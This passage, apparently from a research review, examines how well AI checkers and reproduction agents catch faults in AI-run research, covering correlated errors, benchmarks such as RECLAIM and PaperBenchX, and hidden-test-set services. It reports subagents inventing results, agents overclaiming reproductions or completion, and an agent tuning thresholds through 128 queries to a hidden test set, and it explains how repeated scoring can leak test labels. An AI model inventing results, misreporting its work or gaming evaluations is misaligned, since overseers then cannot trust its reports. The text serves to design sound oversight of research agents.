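Two checkers that never communicate can still tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. Each checker then misses 20% of all faults. If their misses are independent within each half, both will miss (0.05² + 0.35²) / 2, or about 6%, of all faults, instead of the 4% (0.2²) expected if their misses were independent overall.

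### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation of errors between pairs of models, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. The correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60.

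Kohli converts this average into a number of *effective votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is now the average correlation. Nine judges give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

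All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 9% of the time.

To test whether hard questions explained the shared errors, Kohli grouped the questions by how much the annotators disagreed. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of simulated independent judges, or 13.5% with finer groups. Questions that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that are hard for models, so difficulty may explain more of the gap. On questions where the annotators were almost evenly split, some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

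Choosing a checking model from another company makes its errors only somewhat more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against about 13% for random guesses. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, average agreement was 60%, against 33% for random guesses, and a shared company added only 2 points.

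More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A laboratory that upgrades both its research agent and its checker may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors could be common to both.

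*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that models also share errors in specialised subjects. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, averaging 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. I wouldn't apply the 0.77 to agents that check research, because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasters err in the same direction.

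None of these measurements comes from agents checking research. Two agents that each spend hours examining a study make many choices, which could make their errors less alike. They could also both overlook the same thing at the start. A laboratory could measure the correlation between two checkers' errors by planting faults in old studies. If each checker missed 20 of 100 planted faults and their errors were independent, they would both miss about four of the same faults. Ten shared misses would mean a correlation of about 0.4.

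### Two studies that people read closely

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, describes two case studies in which agents checked other agents during real research. In one, the question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing the model's weights. In the other, the task was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both, and a coordinating agent could delegate tasks to subagents.

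The researchers found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five, and none reached the final papers. The paper doesn't describe the individual cases or explain how the agent caught each one. The agent might have opened the result files, rerun something or noticed an implausible number, and these would be very different evidence of how well it can check.

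The coordinating agent was hardly independent, since it belonged to the same system as the subagents, had their reports and needed their results to finish its paper. It still caught the inventions, which suggests that an explicit instruction to check can be useful without full independence. But five catches out of five is weak evidence of a high catch rate, because an agent that caught only 55% of such cases would still catch five in a row about 5% of the time. The count also leaves out any invention that both the coordinating agent and the human readers missed.

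The human readers examined the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs, according to the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. In one run, an agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository.

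The logs also helped explain why the papers were poor. The agent studying personality traits had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it got some early positive results with the first, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. A reviewer with only the finished paper would have struggled to discover this. The researchers analysed the logs with help from AI tools.

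The agents also had their drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a conference review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits. But it listed serious and minor problems together, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An external AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Letting an agent choose which of its reviews to emphasise undermines the check, even if the reviewers are independent.

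Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell how accurate the subagent's reviews were, because both papers deserved rejection. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have looked just as accurate.

The two studies show that subagents sometimes invent results, that a coordinating agent can catch them, and that an agent can report honest negative results that are still poor science, but two studies are too few to establish how often any of this happens. A further run on the tabular-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent program, produced similar failures, so they are less likely to be specific to one model. The agents knew that they were being evaluated, and the expert reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The clean result on misrepresentation contrasts with the many false claims that the AI judge flagged in Lee and colleagues' benchmark.

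### Reading the evidence or producing more

Critics can argue that a second agent reading the same evidence adds little, since an invented number repeated throughout the record will look consistent to both agents. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's criticism of its own work isn't an independent check, and that a discovery is trustworthy when an external verifier decides what counts. They cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent whose developers found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. Of the nine systems in their survey that ran a closed research loop, only one had external validation within the loop, and it predated language-model agents.

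Better ways of combining verdicts don't solve the problem either. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even when they could use the correct answers. Sending a study to a person only when the checkers disagree is no safer, because nobody will look for the faults that both checkers miss.

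However, a checker can produce evidence that the first agent's record doesn't contain. Suppose a checker removes every picture that appears in both the training and test folders, retrains the classifier and gets 81% accuracy. That result is informative even if both agents run on the same model, because it comes from the training run rather than the model's opinion of the paper. Bai and colleagues' comparison of checkers that could run code with checkers that could only read it supports this view.

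*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) shows that new evidence can greatly change the verdicts of the same AI judges. In the study, three small language models judged factual claims, half of which had been altered by changing a number or a name. Without references, the models tended to miss the same false claims, with correlations of 0.40 for altered numbers and 0.37 for altered names. All three accepted a false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent, about 3 times as often for numbers and 18 times as often for names. When each claim came with a trusted reference, the three models never all accepted a false one.

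This was a best case, because the references were reliable by design. In a harder test, where an automatic search supplied the references, the models still accepted fewer false claims than without references, but they also accepted fewer true ones. Looking up a reference is also much easier than designing an experiment, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to research.

The study of personality traits is a closer example. After the subagent rejected a draft, the agent ran the stronger experiments that the subagent had demanded. The review prompted this further work, but the agent only learned that the paper's headline claim was wrong when it then tested a rival method with the same training budget.

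Average correlations may understate the value of such evidence. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that measures of average independence can miss the value of a check that helps mainly in a few cases, particularly those where one vote would change the outcome. An experiment whose results match the readers' judgments on most studies could still be worth running if it settles the close cases.

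A checker that runs its own experiments still isn't fully independent, because it may share the first agent's assumptions when choosing which ones to run. If both agents assume that the test folder contains no training pictures, the second may retrain the classifier ten times without comparing the files. A person can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which tests are most important and requiring the checker to run them, including a comparison of the training and test pictures.

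## How often do reproduction agents reach the wrong verdict?

Few tests of reproduction agents include studies already known to be sound or unsound, which researchers need to measure how often an agent falsely confirms or falsely refutes a result. Most of the evidence covers only how often agents manage to reproduce published papers. A failed attempt isn't necessarily a false refutation, because the agent may just report that it couldn't get the code to run.

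### One hundred recent papers

*RECLAIM*, a benchmark from September 2026, tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the researchers fixed in advance one result to reproduce, the criteria for success, and a limit on computing time. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. For one paper on models that link images and text, the agent had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a public image dataset, within a stated tolerance.

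The agent received the paper, its supplement and links to anything the authors had released. It had to work out the experiment's settings, install the software and manage its own time on the graphics processors. The researchers sorted the papers into three tiers by what the authors had released.

| Tier | Available to the agent | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
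| Retrain | Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| Reimplement | Data | 33 | 5 (15%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two tiers, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best in the third. The four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Each agent tried each paper at most once, so small differences may be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate fell from 41% in the first tier to 27% in the second and 12% in the third. The drop from the first tier to the third is statistically significant, but the drop from the first to the second is not.

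These rates probably understate what the best agents could do, because the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models due to their cost. The other two models they tested were Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. The 41% is also hard to compare with the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, which came from Claude and GPT models working on papers whose code is known to run.

A language model read the transcripts and assigned a main outcome to 372 of the 400 attempts.

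| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the result | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment, but the result fell outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking the result | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released material | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Couldn't build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
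| Copied a number that came with the released files | 9 |

(The count of 72 is one short because the model gave one successful attempt another label.)

In about three quarters of the labelled failures (223 of 299), the agent never properly tested the paper's result. The agent wasn't always to blame. Five of the installation failures happened because software packages weren't available for the cluster's processors, and for seven papers the authors' released files gave a different setting from the paper.

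The 76 results outside the tolerance are harder to interpret. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, a different seed or processor may have shifted the result, or the published number may be wrong. Nobody reproduced the papers by hand on the same machines, so the researchers can't tell these causes apart.

### The agents' own verdicts

The agents often misreported whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the benchmark's auditor confirmed 73, so at least 55 claims (43%) lacked adequate evidence. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes, but the auditor confirmed only 10 of its attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 when the auditor confirmed 27. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a similar finding from a benchmark of scientific workflows, which ran ten models from different developers in the agent program Claude Code. Three quarters of the failed runs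 ended with a message that the work was complete.

An agent that claims success without running the experiment may still reach the correct verdict, since the paper may be right. But it would make the same claim about an unsound paper, so its verdict isn't evidence of whether the paper is right.

*RECLAIM* used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the auditor. The auditor was told to treat the agent's report as unverified and trace every number to the run that produced it. It could recompute a score from saved outputs but didn't repeat the experiment. It graded each attempt from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counted as a reproduction. The agents could see the published numbers, so the grading rules gave a zero if an agent copied the number from the paper, typed it into the code or substituted a different measurement.

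Three people also graded the 396 attempts that had started, without seeing the auditor's grades. Taking the human verdicts as correct, the auditor's F1 score was 0.82. If the people accepted 73 attempts as reproductions, as the auditor did, about 60 attempts were accepted by both, because 2 × 60 / (73 + 73) is about 0.82. Each side would then have accepted about 13 attempts that the other rejected. Only one person graded each attempt, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed.

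### Experiments that experts had already made work

An agent's failure is easier to interpret when someone has already carried out the experiment. For *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), experts built a working version of an experiment from each of 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. They then reran each version on a clean copy of the software, and two other experts reviewed each task.

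The agent received the paper, a description of the task and the scientific software, but not the expert's version. It had to submit a package with a single script that runs everything. The evaluators ran that script from scratch without internet access and graded only the files it produced. The score is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is the mark for criterion *i*, from 0 to 1, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A task counts as fully reproduced if R is above 0.9.

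This benchmark included some of the strongest models of September 2026, and they still failed to fully reproduce most tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 13 full reproductions out of 93 and an average score of 59%. Claude Fable 5.1 had 12 full reproductions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer version of the best agent in *RECLAIM*, had seven. On 71 of the 93 tasks, none of the ten agents achieved a full reproduction.

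The threshold is strict, and an agent can lose marks for leaving out evidence even if its main number is right, so GPT-6 Astra's 86% failure rate is not a false refutation rate. Still, an operator who treated every failure as evidence against the paper would have been misled about dozens of experiments that an expert had gotten to work.

The agents mostly fell short at the last stage, processing the outputs and showing that those outputs support the claim. The median mark for this stage was 40%, compared with about 73% for setting up the model and the same for running it. In one task on an optical component, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for the final stage. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulation can run without errors, give plausible numbers and still represent the wrong physical system. Such a run can easily lead to a false refutation because its log shows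 no sign of a problem.

Average scores also varied by field, from 34% for certain radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so a laboratory can't assume that an agent's overall score applies to its own subject.

Training agents specifically for this work may reduce the failures. Hughes (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026) trained a fairly small model, Faraday, using grades from an automated judge. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't trained on. But if all the papers an agent practises on are sound, this training could make it too ready to confirm results, because it would never be rewarded for showing that a result fails.

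### When checkers contradict each other

When two agents test the same claim and reach opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, a large public experiment, produced hundreds of such cases. Hugging Face (2026), a company that hosts AI models and data, ran it from 15 July to 2 August. Participants directed coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and published a logbook of each attempt. A language model judged the logbooks claim by claim.

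Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and at least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%. The participants fully reproduced 266 papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

An unofficial recount on the company's forum found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical claim that covered values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. The first agent tested α = 2/3 and found that the claim failed. The second tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge accepted both verdicts because it assessed whether the evidence in each logbook supported that logbook's conclusion.

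A laboratory could use disagreements like these to estimate its checkers' error rate. If two checkers are each wrong with probability *e*, and φ is the correlation between their errors, they disagree on a share

2e(1 − e)(1 − φ)

of claims. Suppose they disagree on 18%. If their errors are independent, each is wrong 10% of the time. If the correlation is 0.4, each is wrong about 18% of the time, because some of their errors coincide and cause no disagreement. The calculation should include only claims that both checkers decided.

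According to *RECLAIM*, the organisers re-verified every claimed falsification. Abid reports that this review disproved some of them, making them false refutations. Other problems were real, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function whose code didn't match the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding (filler added to make texts equally long). Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. The review also found that some false confirmations occurred because shorter experiments missed counterexamples that appeared only in long runs.

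### What the points rewarded

The challenge's scoring rules may have encouraged some of the weak verdicts. Hugging Face awarded two points for each claim that a participant fully reproduced or fully falsified, one for a "toy-scale" reproduction and none otherwise. Scoring both full results equally was sensible because it gave participants no reason to favour agreement with the paper. But an honest "inconclusive" earned nothing, and the rules set no penalty for a wrong verdict.

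Suppose an agent thinks its verdict has a probability *p* of being right, and a right verdict earns two points. Without a penalty, submitting the verdict always pays at least as well as admitting uncertainty. If a wrong verdict costs *c* points, submitting pays only when

2p > c(1 − p).

The penalty would have to be 18 points to discourage verdicts with less than a 90% chance of being right. The organisers could apply it only to verdicts that somebody had checked.

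Ranking participants by total points also favoured quantity. The top two participants each published more than 350 logbooks during the 19-day challenge, or about 18 a day. Quick checks could earn as many points as full experiments. In *Falsification logbook*, a participant declared all six claims of a paper false after a few seconds of arithmetic on the paper's own tables, without running any model. One claim reported a drop of 45%, but the participant calculated 35%. Finding such a slip is useful, but it doesn't show that the underlying experiment was wrong. If the judge accepted all six verdicts, the participant earned 12 points, the same as for six full experiments.

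The toy-scale category was meant for smaller experiments, which Hugging Face's guide for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed only where the real setup was unavailable or infeasible. The agent had to label the test as toy-scale and explain what had prevented a full one.

In one logbook, a participant tested a paper that presented a dataset for recommending AI agents to users. The participant had Claude Haiku 4.5 solve five maths problems, and it got four right. The participant described this as consistent with all five of the paper's claims, but such a small test can establish little. One of the claims was that the dataset contains 111,179 queries, which solving five maths problems can't test. The participant expected one point per claim, though the judge may have decided otherwise.

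The organisers checked the prize-winners themselves instead of relying on the points. They required full records of the agents' sessions only for two special prizes. Without such a record, a judge can't tell whether a participant made several attempts and published only the one that gave a clear verdict.

### How much a verdict should change your mind

Bayes' rule shows how much to trust an agent's success or failure at reproducing a study. Assume that 80% of studies are sound, and that the agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. For 1,000 studies, the expected results are as follows.

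| | Reproduced | Not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 328 | 472 | 800 |
| Unsound | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Total | 338 | 662 | 1,000 |

Of the 338 studies that the agent reproduces, 328 are sound. A success therefore raises the chance that a study is sound from 80% to 97%:

P(sound | success) = (0.41 × 0.80) / (0.41 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) ≈ 0.97.

A failure is much less informative. Of the 662 studies that the agent fails to reproduce, 190 are unsound, so a failure raises the chance that a study is unsound only from 20% to 29%. The increase is small because the agent also fails to reproduce many sound studies.

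The best reproduction rate on the Run tier of *RECLAIM* was 41%, but nobody had established that all of those papers were sound. If 80% were sound and the agent reproduced 5% of the unsound papers, it must have reproduced 50% of the sound ones, since 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. A failed reproduction would then raise the chance that a paper is unsound from 20% to 32%.

The 5% is a guess, because neither *RECLAIM* nor *PaperBenchX* included papers with results known to be false and so could not measure how often agents confirm them. The guess matters more for interpreting successful reproductions than failed ones. The next table keeps the share of sound studies at 80% and varies the agent's two rates.

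| Sound studies reproduced | Unsound studies reproduced | Chance of soundness after a success | Chance of unsoundness after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 5% | 97% | 29% |
| 90% | 5% | 99% | 70% |
| 41% | 30% | 85% | 23% |
| 41% | 41% | 80% | 20% |

A failed reproduction is far more informative when the agent is more capable, as the second row shows. The third row could describe an agent that sometimes copies the expected number. The last row applies when the fault is in the code, such as a leak of test images, and the agent only reruns that code.

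Repeating a failed attempt helps only if the attempts fail for different reasons. Under the original assumptions, five independent failures would raise the chance that the paper is unsound to 73%. But if the paper omits the learning rate, all five agents may fail because they lack it, and the later failures then add little evidence.

Reports are more useful when they separate "the agent couldn't test the result" from "the agent tested the result and it failed". Suppose the agent properly tests half of the sound studies and half of the unsound ones, and reports the rest as inconclusive. To keep the overall reproduction rates at 41% and 5%, it must reproduce 82% of the sound studies it properly tests and 10% of the unsound ones. A failure in a proper test then raises the chance that a study is unsound to 56%, compared with 29% when the two outcomes are combined, and an inconclusive report leaves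 it at 20%.

### Causes of wrong verdicts, and remedies

Most false confirmations happen because the agent's test could have succeeded even if the claim were false.

| Cause of a false confirmation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent copies the number from the paper or from old files | Hide the results, delete old outputs, and trace the new number to a run |
| The agent tests a smaller or different experiment | Fix the experiment and its minimum size in advance |
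| The supplied code contains a leak or bug | Write new code and compare the training and test files |
| The test misses the cases where the claim fails | Test the limits of the stated range, and run for as long as the claim requires |
| The agent or operator keeps trying until the numbers match | Record and count every attempt |
| The operator accepts the agent's own report | Have a separate grader examine the outputs |

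False refutations usually come from a failure to carry out the original experiment properly.

| Cause of a false refutation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't install or run | Report no verdict, and try the authors' versions and hardware |
| The agent runs the wrong experiment or uses the wrong file | Have someone confirm the settings and file hashes before the run |
| The paper omits a necessary detail | Ask the authors, and record the exchange |
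| The agent's new code contains a mistake | Reproduce a trusted number first |
| Results vary between seeds or processors | Use several seeds and a tolerance based on the variation |
| The agent gives up early | Require a second attempt before anyone reports a failure |

Early stopping may be common, since failed attempts in *RECLAIM* used on average only 29% of their computing allowance.

Scientists call reproducing a trusted number first a *positive control*. In the loss-function study, the checker would first train the classifier with the standard loss function, which should give about 81.0% accuracy. If it gets 74%, something is wrong with its setup, and a low accuracy with the new loss function isn't evidence against the reported gain. If it gets 81% with both, it has much better grounds for saying that the gain isn't real. Agents that succeeded in *RECLAIM* after rebuilding a method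 similarly compared a rebuilt component with a number in the paper before running the full experiment.

An operator can also require the agent to give a specific reason for a refutation, which a person can then check. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare papers with their code and a second automated pass challenge every finding. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, citing lines of code and passages of text for each. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged two incorrect and another ten incorrect or trivial at most, 10% in all. Agents can therefore be reliable about specific discrepancies even when they often fail to reproduce whole papers. But the review didn't measure how many discrepancies the agent missed, and a discrepancy doesn't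 always make a paper's result wrong.

General concerns about a paper are harder to use for estimating how often agents are wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them. Unless someone checks those concerns, nobody can tell whether that many papers have problems or the agent raises many false alarms.

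A laboratory can measure its own agent's error rates by testing it on old studies, some that people have carefully reproduced and others with planted faults. The test has to be fairly large to support the 5% assumed above. An agent that falsely confirms 5% of unsound studies would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of making no mistakes on 20 of them. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the laboratory would need to give the agent 59 unsound studies and see no false confirmations. The result would still apply only to faults like the planted ones.

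## What does test data outside the agent's reach catch?

A reproduction agent's verdict on the 83.0% is useful only if the agent can carry out the experiment. A laboratory can instead measure the finished classifier's accuracy, without repeating the training, on pictures that the research agent has never been able to read. A classifier that memorised leaked answers will do worse on those pictures.

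### Keeping the data away from the agent

In the loss-function study, the laboratory would give the agent the training pictures and keep the validation and test sets on a machine the agent can't access. While it works, the agent could ask for scores on the validation set but not on the test set.

To get a validation score, the agent submits a classifier to a separate service, which runs it on the hidden pictures and returns the accuracy. The service rejects any requests beyond a limit that the laboratory set in advance. At the end, the agent names one classifier, and the service scores it once on the test data.

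The test data has to be inaccessible to the agent, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to look. Bertran and colleagues left the validation files out of the workspace, so their explorers could use them only through an evaluation program. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for machine-learning competitions whose programs are scored in a separate container, an isolated software environment. The isolation matters because the scoring service runs code that the agent wrote, and if that code could read the labels and use the network, it could send the labels back to the agent.

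The laboratory should hide the test pictures as well as their labels, because an agent that can interpret images could label the pictures itself and train on them.

Hidden labels also don't help if the agent can work out the answers from something else it has. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs by agents on 100 research tasks. One task was to learn from examples how to solve differential equations, but its README file gave the exact solution to one of them, sin(πx). An agent submitted that formula without reading the training data, and its error on the hidden test was close to zero. A judge ruled the run invalid, but nobody could have told that from the score.

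### What a single hidden score shows

Suppose the true accuracy of the agent's classifier is 81%, and the reported 83.0% came from the wrong run or from leaked labels. On 10,000 hidden pictures, the classifier will score about 81%. Chance will move that score by more than 0.8 points only 5% of the time, so one measurement is enough to expose the 2-point error.

Reporting only the best of 40 seeds is harder to catch. In the example, accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.93 points. The random choice of 10,000 test pictures would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.39, so most of the variation must come from real differences between the trained classifiers. The winning classifier would still score about 82.6% on new pictures, because it is better than the average one. That score is correct for this classifier but misleading about the loss function, which had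 no effect. To find this out, the checker still needs to rerun the training with fresh seeds.

Testing on hidden data can't reveal a poorly tuned baseline. Both classifiers get accurate scores, but the comparison between them is still unfair. Hidden data also won't detect a mismatch between the code and the paper if the code that was actually run produces a classifier that is right 83% of the time.

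### When the agent can ask again

The agent learns something about the hidden data from each score. One of the agents that Fei and colleagues studied, running on the model GLM-5.2, had to detect attacks in three collections of network traffic. It trained ordinary classifiers to estimate how likely each connection was to be an attack, then had to choose the thresholds above which a connection would count as one.

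The agent wrote a script that sent one candidate threshold after another to the scoring service, read back the accuracy on the hidden test, and kept the best threshold for each collection. It did this instead of choosing the thresholds on data set aside from training. The service recorded 128 calls. One threshold was 0.99992, a value that few people would have picked without seeing the test scores. The judge marked this run as valid.

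Fei and colleagues conclude that this tuning produced most of the agent's reported margin over the best published result. They give no score on fresh data, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Trying 128 options doesn't necessarily inflate a score by much if the options are fixed in advance. By the reasoning behind the earlier bound for short prompts, the best of them will, with 95% confidence, score within 2.1 points of its true accuracy on 10,000 examples, compared with 1.4 points for a single option. But the thresholds may also have adapted to the mix of attacks in the test data. Any resulting gain could persist on more data from the same source, and the comparison would still be unfair to methods tuned without test scores.

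An agent can extract much more if it uses earlier scores to design later submissions. If a service scores lists of answers to a test with 10,000 examples and two equally common categories, an agent could submit 128 lists of random guesses, reverse every list that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote for each example. The combined list would score about 53.6%, or about 60% with 1,000 lists. The same method would score 50% on new examples, because the agent has learned only which guesses happened to match the test answers.

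A query limit stops these attacks, but the safe limit depends on how much data the score is based on. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test models on 32 of a benchmark's 107 tasks and predict their scores on the full set. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and had it search for the best way to choose the tasks and make the prediction. To score each method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models and predicted the sixth, leaving out each model in turn, and told the agent the average error. They hid a seventh model's results from the agent.

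| | First candidate method | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the six models used for feedback | 2.43 points | 0.01 points |
| Error on the hidden seventh model | 3.90 points | 4.00 points |

The agent tried only 34 candidate methods, so a limit of 50 requests wouldn't have protected the score. The feedback was an average of just 12 errors, two for each model, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so the agent could find a method that fitted the six models almost perfectly by chance.

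The agent could read the six models' results and fit them directly, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of repeated scoring. The hidden set was a single model, so the small rise from 3.90 to 4.00 means little. Still, that one model was enough to show that the agent had made no progress, although the validation score suggested it had practically solved the problem.

### Making each answer less informative

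The service can limit what each reply reveals, as well as the number of requests. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed returning a hidden score only when it differs too much from the score on the agent's own data. Suppose the agent measures 83.0% accuracy on pictures it can see. If the accuracy on the hidden pictures is 82.8%, the service repeats 83.0%. If the hidden accuracy is 81.0%, the gap exceeds a threshold, so the service returns 81.0% with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such replies. It also adds noise to the threshold, so that the agent can't learn much from whether the gap crossed it. The service can answer a great many requests this way, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

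Blum and Hardt (2015) designed *The Ladder* for public competitions, where entrants can see the best score so far. The service reports a new best score only if a submission beats the old one by more than a set step, such as 0.5 points, and it rounds the new score to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. This defeats the random-guessing attack because nearly all the lists get the same reply, so the agent can't tell which did slightly better than chance.

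Bertran and colleagues took this further by removing the numbers. In a companion to their experiment with short prompts, the procedure was as follows:

1. The researchers fix a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements before the work starts.
2. The explorer trains a model and submits it.
3. The service measures the model's error on the hidden validation data. If the error is lower than the best so far, the model becomes the new best and the service replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
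4. The explorer uses the reply to decide what to try next, and continues until it reaches either limit.

The explorer learns about the validation data only from this list of replies, so the number of possible lists limits how far the explorer can overfit, just as the number of possible prompts did for the reproducer.

The first reply is always "improved", because there is no earlier model to beat. By the *j*-th improvement, the other *j* − 1 improvements could have come at any of the remaining T − 1 submissions, where T is the limit. The number of possibilities is the binomial coefficient

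N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1).

Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give the largest likely gap between a model's validation error and its true error:

ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / 2n ).

Here *n* is the number of validation examples and δ_j is the permitted chance of failure at improvement *j*. Bertran and colleagues split a total permitted failure chance of 5% equally among the seven improvements. The margins for 5,000 examples are as follows.

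| Improvement | Possible lists of replies | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points |

The margin grows slowly because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of lists. If the service returned exact accuracies instead, each reply could take 5,001 values, and by the same calculation the margin for 50 replies would be about 21 points. Unlike the bound for short prompts, this one covers the explorer's own models, but it fails if someone chooses the limits after seeing the replies.

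On all eight datasets, explorers that received only yes-or-no replies did as well on the holdout data as explorers that received full scores, or slightly better. Bertran and colleagues ran each condition three times. They suggest that the agents mostly chose between strategies whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no reply.

The researchers also calculated tighter margins for the five classification datasets, using a formula that accounts for the smaller random variation in accuracies far from 50%.

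| Dataset | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial gene-expression data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Census records | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet (pictures in 1,000 categories) | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures in 10 categories) | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margins. If the margins around an early model and a later one don't overlap, the later model is almost certainly better.

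The experiment doesn't show that yes-or-no replies prevented any harm, because the explorers that received full scores didn't visibly overfit either. Those explorers had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches. The explorers that overfitted on purpose could read the validation examples directly, so the experiment didn't test how much an equally determined agent could extract from scores alone.

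For the loss-function study, the protected feedback would be too imprecise to settle the claim. With 10,000 validation pictures, the tighter margin at the seventh improvement would be about 2.5 points, which is larger than the claimed gain of 2.0. A single score on test data never used for feedback has a 95% margin of about 0.7 points. The laboratory can use yes-or-no replies to guide the search, but it should take the reported number from the final test.

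That final score is trustworthy only on the first test. If an operator restarts the agent after a disappointing result and tests again, the final data have become feedback. The service should therefore count requests by project or operator, since each new copy of the agent would otherwise get a new allowance of requests.

### Overfitting or a faulty measurement?

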